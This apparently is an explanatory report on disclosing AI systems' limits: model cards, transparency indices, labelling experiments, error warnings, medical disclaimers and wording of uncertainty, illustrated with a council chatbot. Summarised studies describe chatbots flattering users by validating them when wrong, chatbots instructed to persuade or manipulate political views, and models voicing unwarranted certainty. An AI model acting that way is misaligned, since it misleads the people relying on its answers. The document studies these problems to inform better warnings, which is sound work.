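The first of these duties were to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, buyers can copy the article's list into their contracts.

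In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that a device's labelling, which includes the manual, explain the model's inputs and outputs, the data the developer used to build and test it, its performance, and its known limitations. The draft suggests a model card as a way to present this information. FDA guidance is a recommendation, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions when it applies to sell the device.

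A more detailed requirement applied to software in American hospitals that the FDA may never review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. From January 2025, certified systems that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes these as covering who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its performance, and plans for monitoring it.

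The rule in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) called for complete, up-to-date descriptions in plain language. But it also let developers mark some fields as unavailable, including the results of tests on data from other sources and on the hospital's own patients. A hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model would have needed those results most, since the model did much worse at Michigan Medicine than in Epic's own analysis.

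ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December 2026, removes the source attributes, users' access to them, and the duty to manage the tools' risks, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers may still owe customers similar information under contracts, FDA requirements or anti-discrimination laws. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in later rules, but The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) calls it unclear whether new transparency requirements will follow. For now, an American hospital that wants the 31 fields should write them into its contract.

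### What developers disclose in practice

When documentation is voluntary, developers tend to leave out the limits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Fewer than one card in five had a limitations section. A developer who has just trained a model can describe the training from memory, but has to run new tests to describe where the model fails.

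Those cards are now old, and many belonged to small projects. Large companies have more staff to write such documents, but their record is uneven too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model on which others build products. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

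Part of the fall comes from a harder test. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, two of which came last. But some companies also became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the index, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose reports the researchers compiled.

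To someone assessing a model's limits, the gaps in testing matter more than the average scores. Most companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Suppose 30 of 100 test questions were in a model's training data, and the model answers all 30 correctly but only 60% of the other 70. It scores 30 + 42 = 72%, but a user with new questions should expect 60%. Outsiders can't correct the score without knowing the overlap.

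The companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for documents before they sign, but four companies are too few to be sure. The index measures only disclosure. IBM scored 95 because it published nearly everything the researchers looked for, and a company whose model is often wrong could earn the same score.

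### Labels in a market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad ones, or "lemons". They will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling, the average quality drops, and the price drops again. The same could happen to the market for AI products if buyers can't judge their quality.

Erlei and colleagues tested how much a label would help. They paid 330 people to make 30 decisions each: whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for every right answer and learned after each decision whether it was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. (One passage of the paper gives 15% as the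 lemons' error rate, but its payoffs fit the lower accuracy.)

The researchers varied the number of lemons (three, six or nine in ten) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label. This was partial disclosure, because a third of the lemons had high accuracy scores: they had done well in tests but failed in use because they had learned from poor data. A final group of 30 people, all in the market with nine lemons, also saw a rating of each system's data, which identified every lemon.

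From these figures one can work out how often a participant should expect a right answer from the AI:

| Lemons in the pool | Picking any system | Picking only systems with a high accuracy label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% |

The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own. With six lemons, the label therefore makes the AI a better choice than deciding alone, when it would otherwise be a worse one. With nine, even a system labeled highly accurate is a poor choice, because three of the four systems with that label are lemons.

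Partial disclosure changed which systems participants chose, but not how often they used the AI. With three lemons, participants given partial disclosure got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions than those who saw only names. The gain was 0.8 with six lemons. With nine it was 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance.

People without labels overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped. The accuracy label did not correct this either. In the market with nine lemons, participants with no label or only the accuracy label still delegated about a third of their decisions to the AI, though they would have done better to delegate none.

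Full disclosure brought a much larger gain, about three more right answers in ten. Yet these participants handed over only 58% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was 90% accurate. On average this cost them 147 coins, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust as possible reasons. A good label can therefore nearly end the use of bad systems and still leave people relying too little on good ones.

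The experiment probably overstates the effect a label would have in a real market. Its lemons performed worse than a coin toss, which few real products do, so avoiding them was unusually beneficial. Every label was accurate, participants knew what share of lemons would have a high score, and sellers could not change their prices or products in response. A real company whose model does well on a test that favours it has an incentive to publish the score and not disclose the data. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence from food labelling that makers of healthier products volunteer nutrition facts while others often don't, and that mandatory labels shift demand because they show the bad figures too.

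If there is room for only two facts, the experiment suggests including an accuracy figure and how closely the test cases resemble the cases in use. Buyers who had only the accuracy figure could not pick out a third of the lemons.

### Whether anyone reads these documents

Critics object that limits documents are full of technical terms, are kept where few people look, and go unread. ONC relied on this objection when it withdrew the source attributes. Developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with them, according to The National Law Review, and the law firm Reed Smith noted that the earlier proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Less than two years before, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers for the source attributes.

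The objection is plausible, since a nurse with an alert on her screen has no time to read 31 fields. But the developers who reported the lack of interest were also the ones who had to fill in the fields. The rule required them to give access only to "a limited set of identified users", which partly explains the low readership among clinicians in general.

Readership is also a poor measure if a few readers make decisions for many. Suppose 1,000 people at a hospital respond to sepsis alerts, and only the five on its purchasing committee open the document. If those five learn from it that the usual threshold misses most sepsis in young adults, and set a lower one, the other 995 work with a better alert too.

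Some buyers did want the fields. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement as it was, and that hospitals and clinicians objected to its removal because it would shift the work of vetting AI onto them. This strongly suggests that they saw some value in the fields, though it doesn't prove they had been using them.

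There is better evidence that researchers and journalists pass such information on. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition of their index, in 2023, received press coverage and informed the EU's transparency rules for general-purpose models. For the second edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Very few of these companies' customers probably read the index itself. The lower scores in 2025 suggest that publicity did not sustain the gains for long, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

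Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that people notice whether a card exists, but we cannot tell from it whether they read the section on limitations or chose better models as a result.

The case for these documents is therefore stronger for hospitals, councils and auditors than for individuals. A committee member or journalist will usually copy one sentence, so each limitation should include its own figures, date and version number and make sense by itself. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no committee to read the document for her and will probably see only what is on the screen. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting the essential facts beside the decision instead of in a separate document. Their participants saw the facts this way, by pointing at a system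 before choosing it.

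## Warning users that the system can be wrong

A resident who opens the council's chatbot will see a line or two of warning near the text box, not the document the manager read before approving the chatbot. Whoever writes the warning has to decide which errors to cover, when to show it, and whether to ask the resident to do anything.

A general warning, such as the notice on ChatGPT's home page in early 2023, is the same for every answer. A targeted warning names the kinds of task or content on which the system tends to fail. Three possible warnings for the council are:

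- General: "This chatbot can make mistakes."
- General, with an instruction: "This chatbot can make mistakes. Check important information."
- Targeted, with an instruction: "Answers in Polish sometimes give last year's deadline. Check the date on the benefits page before you apply."

A warning could appear once when someone first opens the chatbot, permanently under the text box, or inside every answer. Researchers have tested several of these options but rarely compared them.

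### General warnings

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three case descriptions and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

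These students hardly listened to ChatGPT in the first place. In earlier studies of advice-taking, people moved about 30% of the way towards the advice on average, twice as far as these students did. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could not reduce it further. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Its confidence interval is consistent with a true rate of change anywhere from about 8% to 32% with the warning.

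The trial also could not show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice, because every case was deliberately ambiguous. A student who followed the instruction to check would have found support for both diagnoses. The warning may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned students, but that difference could be due to chance.

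A second experiment used questions that did have right and wrong answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the LSAT questions wrong half the time. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the full context. Another group saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted, and a third got the reasoning without a stated answer. The table shows how often people changed their first LSAT answer to match advice that differed from it.

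| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced over-reliance, but only the reminder did so without also reducing the use of right advice. This is the best result here for a general warning, and the reminder took participants hardly any extra time. But the result is fragile, because Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of the balance between right and wrong advice followed, across the two tasks and several definitions of "following", and only this one passed the usual test of significance. The reminder did not improve the balance on the jar questions, and it did not significantly raise final scores on either task. Participants had also agreed not to consult outside sources,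 so they could "verify" an answer only by rethinking it.

The jar questions illustrate how a warning that makes people more cautious overall can help users of a poor chatbot but harm users of a good one. The reminder cut the share of people who fully adopted bad advice from 32% to 21%, but the share who fully adopted good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%. The second drop could be due to chance. If it is real, and a system gives good advice in 50 of 100 disagreements with its users, the reminder prevents 5 or 6 mistakes but also 4 improvements. If the advice is good in 90 of the 100, the reminder prevents about 1 mistake and about 7 improvements.

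Warnings can also change what people think of AI without changing what they believe after reading its output. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) showed people a misleading article written by AI. They compared a simple disclaimer, a longer message beforehand meant to lower trust in AI-generated information, and a correction of the article's claims afterwards. An earlier preprint of the study describes two experiments with 1,223 people in total. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the measures aimed at the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods. The correction did help, according to the Royal Society's media release on the study. But someone has to know which claim is false to correct it, and a provider that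 knew this could fix the answer instead.

A disclaimer can make a text seem more trustworthy. The preprint *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on how people judge scientific information written by AI. In the third, the researchers found no difference between a basic disclaimer and none, but a disclaimer about AI's limitations raised the text's credibility ratings, as did one about AI's strengths. Perhaps readers took the admission of limitations as a sign of honesty. The experiments measured people's opinions of the text and did not test decisions based on it.

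Blanchard et al. had little evidence for their conclusion that general warnings are easy to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning or disclaimer (Kiyak et al., Spearing et al., and Bo et al.). This evidence gives providers no good reason to remove a general warning, but they should not rely on the warning to protect against errors.

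### Asking people to check

A warning can tell users to check the system's answers. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports a test of this kind of warning in a Canadian university course on databases in spring 2024, where 199 students could use a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment. For some students, each reply ended with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." The first question was hard and the tutor often explained it badly. After using the tutor, students' marks fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

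The researchers write that the reminders "may" reduce over-reliance on wrong advice, and their figures don't justify a stronger claim. Of the students who saw reminders, 42% kept their first answer, compared with 36% of those who did not. With about 100 students in each group, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

When asked beforehand whether they trusted chatbots to be accurate, these students gave an average answer of 3.15 out of 7, which leans toward disagreement. Many still changed their answers after talking to the tutor. What people say about trusting or checking AI is therefore a poor guide to what they do with its advice.

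Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, the largest survey on the subject. Seventy per cent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers. Most readers of a warning that "AI can make mistakes" therefore already believe it.

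Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least some of the time. Some described methods that would catch many errors, such as opening the sources a chatbot cites or asking an expert. Other methods are weaker. A few people compared answers from several AI tools, which may make the same mistake. And 11% checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which misses the errors that look right, where users most need a warning.

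Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight words they liked or disliked in sample notices. For every person who marked "Verify the results" as unhelpful, four marked it as helpful. For "AI can make mistakes", the ratio was only 1.5 to one. Some respondents wanted the notices to explain how to check quickly, how often the AI is wrong, and on which subjects. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?" Others said that having to check defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

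Three of the five researchers work at Google, which sells such tools, and the other two at the Ad Council Research Institute. Their finding that people prefer an instruction to a bare warning is plausible and would be easy to act on. Their advice to describe how the models are improving deserves more caution. Respondents liked phrases such as "constantly improving", but such phrases don't help a reader decide whether to trust an answer, and may reassure her when she ought to check it. The survey also measured people's preferences, and people can ignore a notice they like.

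The council can make its instruction easier to follow by linking to the page that lists this year's deadlines. A resident told to "check important information" has to work out which information is important and where to look. With the link, checking a deadline would take a few seconds. Blanchard and colleagues found that the more reliable effects came from features that make checking easier, such as cited sources, though sources attached to single answers raise other problems.

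### Naming where the system fails

Targeted warnings give people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of where a model tends to go wrong. They set three requirements for these descriptions:

- Actionable: the user can tell when to rely on the AI and, if it is wrong, what to do instead.
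- Simple: the description is short and easy to remember.
- Significant: it covers common failures, or those with the worst consequences.

According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people spot errors and rely on the AI appropriately in all three kinds of task. This is the most encouraging result for any warning about error, but it comes from one study, done before most people had used chatbots. Blanchard and colleagues add that none of the studies they reviewed compared risky and less risky content in the same experiment. We therefore don't know whether people told that a chatbot is unreliable about deadlines would check the deadlines it gives more often and the opening hours less often.

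The requirements are easy to apply to the council's test results. A suitable warning is "Answers in Polish sometimes give last year's deadline. Check the date on the benefits page." Residents can see from it which part of the answer to doubt and where to find the correct date, and it covers 21 of the 30 errors in the Polish test. It has to be written in Polish, since the people who need it may not read English. "Version 3.2 has a higher error rate in Polish" is simple, but a resident who reads only Polish can't act on it.

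An accurate description of a system's limits can still fail these requirements. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, recruited 418 people in Britain to judge an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. They divided participants into five groups and gave each a different introduction. One group learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the AI's result. Each participant then rated how much they trusted the AI's prediction in 15 cases.

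The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. Learning about the limitation significantly changed how well people's trust matched performance in only three of the six comparisons, and only relative to the group that had received the least information. It made no lasting difference to trust in the system as a whole after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. Trust also did not come to match performance better over the 15 cases.

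The content of the warning may explain the weak result. Participants couldn't tell from a single photograph whether rotating it slightly would have changed the score, so the warning gave them no reason to trust one case less than another. A warning that the AI does badly on blurred photographs, with an instruction to retake the photograph if the mole's edges are unclear, would have been easier to use.

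Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they had read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. But the method exaggerates this contrast. Suppose every participant rates their trust at 70%, and the AI is right in 70% of one set of cases and 50% of another. The mismatch is zero in the first set and 20 points in the second, even though the cases had no effect on trust. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introductions explained about 5%. The study also did not measure whether anyone followed the AI's advice.

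### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

Two papers from 2026 test warnings about other dangers, and their results seem to conflict. One concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and the third also added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

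The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two fuller labels made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These labels did not significantly change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The gap between opinion and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The fuller labels lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their intervals for belief in being right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the experiment does not rule out a useful effect on that belief. The result for making amends is firmer,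 at least for the longest label, whose interval excludes a benefit above 0.09.

The other paper, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), reports two experiments. In them, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that had been told to change their views, usually by arguing against their starting position. The first experiment was about housing policy, and in the second each conversation was about one of 15 political questions. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can be told to persuade or manipulate, and may present information "in a biased or selective way".

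The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, with an interval of 37% to 59%. Without it, views moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced that movement by an average of about 2 points, but this average weights the topics differently from the percentage. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no detectable benefit. People's trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it relied mostly on people's own reports of their views, so some participants who had just read about manipulation may have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had moved them.

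Several differences between the experiments could explain the results. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the theory that people resist persuasion when they recognise it. People are more likely to want to resist a chatbot that argues against their politics than one that tells them they were right in a family conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings, such as feeling understood, which their labels did not change. They also suggest that people may believe that others fall for flattery but doubt that they would themselves.

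Neither result carries over directly to factual errors. In all three experiments, the danger was present in every conversation, so heeding the warning was never a mistake. If a chatbot gets 95% of its answers right, a resident who discounts them all will lose far more than she gains. Someone who resists a political argument can also keep the view she already held, but a resident who asks when she must claim an allowance has no earlier answer, so doubting the chatbot helps her only if she can find the date elsewhere. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs.

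The persuasion experiments do suggest that a few sentences can have an effect when they explain how a system misleads people. The council's equivalent would be "The chatbot sometimes copies dates from old pages", if staff have found that this is the cause. The sycophancy experiment shows that when a warning is tested, a fall in trust is not evidence that people will make better decisions.

### Repeating a warning

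A warning that appears only once is easy to miss. Lawyers for Steven Schwartz, who cited invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, said he probably missed ChatGPT's fuller warnings for this reason. A warning on every answer avoids that problem but may lead to habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal they keep seeing. This is often called alarm fatigue in hospitals and other workplaces with frequent false alarms.

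Bo, Wan and Anderson expect fixed disclaimers like theirs to weaken as people get used to them, and think such notices may suit new or occasional users best. They did not test this. Their participants finished in about ten minutes and saw advice four times, and Kiyak's students saw it three times. None of the experiments on general warnings described here followed people for weeks, so their results may overstate how much a warning helps someone who has seen it 500 times. Kelley and colleagues also advise against repeating vague warnings to regular users, though their evidence is that people dislike such warnings.

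People may also stop checking because the answers are usually right. One of Kelley's respondents checked results at first but grew more trusting after using AI "for an extended period of time". As a chatbot improves, each warning is less likely to accompany an error, so users have less reason to heed it.

A provider can slow this down by showing the warning less often and in better places. In the council's test, 30 of 200 Polish answers were wrong, and 21 of those errors were wrong deadlines. Suppose 60 of the 200 answers contained a deadline.

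| Where the warning appears | Warnings shown | Warnings on a wrong answer | Share on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Polish answer | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Polish answers with a deadline | 60 | 21 | 35% |

The second policy shows less than a third as many warnings, and each is more than twice as likely to be justified. A simple program can find dates in an answer, so the council doesn't need a system that can tell which answers are wrong. But 9 of the 140 answers without a warning are also wrong, and residents who have learned to look for the warning may trust an answer without one. The council could keep a short general notice under the text box for those cases. It should also remove the deadline warning once it has fixed the old pages and a new test confirms that the dates are right. Otherwise residents will keep seeing the warning on correct answers and learn to ignore it.

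### Whether chatbots still warn people about medical advice

Warnings in a model's answers can disappear without an announcement. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

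The starting point is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's disclaimers were also badly distributed, appearing in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a mistake can be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the 1.05% figure does not fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and the four models from 2025 average about 10%. The decline for images is therefore probably real but smaller than they report.

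*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In July 2025, the researchers sent four models 227 questions that patients had asked doctors online. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model advised seeing a medical professional, and the advice was more urgent for more urgent cases. Only 4 of the 160 answers to urgent cases lacked a clear recommendation to see a professional.

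Most of the contradiction arises because the two teams counted different things. Reis and colleagues counted advice such as "You should see a doctor today", but Sharma and colleagues excluded it because it does not mention the model's own limits. Reis and colleagues also used only questions about undiagnosed symptoms, which are more likely to prompt a referral than a question about a blood test. They recorded only the strongest message in each answer, so we can't tell from their figures how many answers also included a disclaimer. Models may have replaced disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" with advice to see one.

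A referral would be an improvement for a patient with chest pain, since she can act on it at once. It helps less when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a confident, wrong "yes". That person needs to know that the answer may be wrong and that a pharmacist can check it. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Fixed warnings achieved little in experiments, so there is more support for adapting the disclaimer than for including one in every answer.

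Both teams queried the models directly instead of through the companies' apps, so they could not see any notice the apps display under the chat window. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so a provider that relies on a model to write its own warnings should count those warnings again with every new version.

### Laws that require a notice

Lawmakers have given more attention to telling users that a chatbot is AI than to warning them that its answers may be wrong. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. Ibrahim and colleagues cite two American examples of legislation on companion chatbots, California's Senate Bill 243 and New York's S9051B, which concerns features considered unsafe for minors. They say recent proposals in this area focus on plain AI disclosure. In their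 experiment, the sentence "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured.

New York legislators have also proposed a separate bill that would require providers of generative AI to display a warning that its output may be inaccurate. Anyone who offers a chatbot there should check the bill's current status before deciding how to word a warning.

Such a rule would be easy to meet. The notice on ChatGPT's home page when Schwartz used it would probably have complied, and it did not stop him from relying on invented cases. The rule would mainly affect providers that display no warning. Lawmakers who wanted a stronger rule could require each provider to name the tasks on which its system does worst and tell users how to check its answers on them. To enforce that, a regulator would need to see the test results behind the warning, because a provider could otherwise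 disclose a harmless weakness instead.

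## Choosing words, numbers or marks to show uncertainty

Suppose the council's chatbot gives each answer a well-calibrated confidence score that residents don't see. Staff have to turn each score into something residents will read correctly and act on. The chatbot could begin a doubtful answer with "I'm not sure, but", print a percentage, highlight a date that may be wrong, link to the page the date came from, or give two possible dates.

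### What readers think "likely" means

People interpret words of probability very differently, though such words seem the most natural choice. Much of the evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel gives its authors a fixed scale, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

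In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Participants read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report, such as one stating that heat waves will very likely become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought its authors meant and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

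One group of 65 people saw only the sentences. For "very likely", 3% of them gave a range entirely above 90%, and 32% gave a range entirely below it. A second group of 67 people could open the panel's scale at any time by clicking a button. They did only slightly better, at 6% and 27%. In both groups, about half gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10%.

The test for a correct range is strict. A reader who answered "85% to 99%" for "very likely" would fail it, but would not be among the 32% whose whole range was too low. Half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained an awkward double negative, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

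In most errors, people read extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, so they took "very likely" to mean something much weaker than intended. Writers seldom notice this because they assume everyone understands the words as they do, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication".

Putting the number in the sentence helps more than defining the word elsewhere. In 2014, Budescu and his co-authors published a larger test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries (covered by Verma, Howgego and Padma for SciDev.Net). One group read the words alone, and the other read versions such as "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the share of readings that matched the panel's scale. That share was small at first,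 so many people probably still misread the sentences with numbers.

If the council's chatbot used "very likely right" for answers with a 95% chance of being right, a resident who took the phrase to mean 70% would expect 30 wrong answers in 100 instead of 5. She might spend an afternoon phoning to check answers that hardly needed it. A better label is "Very likely right: in our September test, 95 of 100 answers with this mark were right." This also makes clear what the number counts, since a bare "95%" could be read as the share of residents who qualify or as how closely the answer matches the benefits page.

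### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Chatbots express doubt in whole phrases more often than on a fixed scale. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of phrase in an experiment with 404 Americans. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource, including a web search. Most also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and presented as coming from a fictional search engine, "AI system A". Four of the eight answers were wrong.

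One group saw AI answers, half of which began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a second group, half the answers began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw AI answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers.

| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
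| Half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with no hedges. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective matters, but agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I" works better than "it". The two groups differed more clearly in how they explained the hedges. About 21% of those who saw the first-person version attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the impersonal one. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again.

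The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, because the researchers assigned them to right and wrong answers at random. They still raised people's accuracy, probably by leading them to rely less on the system, which was right half the time, whereas people who did their own research got 74% right. People in the first-person group searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The hedges also seem to have made people suspicious of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, this group answered correctly about 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge.

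Random hedges would help people much less if the system were usually right. In the first-person group, a hedge on a right answer lowered people's accuracy by 3 points, and a hedge on a wrong answer raised it by about 8. If a system were right 90 times in 100 and hedged at random, people would lose about 3 right answers for every one they gained. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and are imprecise, but they give providers a reason to test whether their systems hedge mostly on wrong answers.

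### How people read an answer without a hedge

A provider that adds hedges to doubtful answers also changes how people read the rest. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities and the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI called Marvin. Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on Marvin about 10% of the time when the opening was doubtful, and nearly 90% of the time when it was either confident, such as "I'm certain it's", or plain, such as "The answer is".

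Participants could freely look up an answer and never saw the system's answers, so real users would probably react less strongly to a hedge. But participants responded similarly to plain and confident openings, so people may take an unhedged answer as a confident one. If the council's chatbot hedges only when its confidence is below 60%, residents may treat an answer at 65% as certain.

Providers also can't assume that a model's natural phrasing reflects its confidence. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, the answers phrased with certainty were right only 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Newer models may do better, but a buyer would have to test them.

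Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence its answers convey to readers. They recruited 301 Americans and gave each 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it computed, which participants did not see.

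In the first experiment, which used the models' usual explanations, people generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. This is partly because the researchers chose questions to cover all levels of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy.

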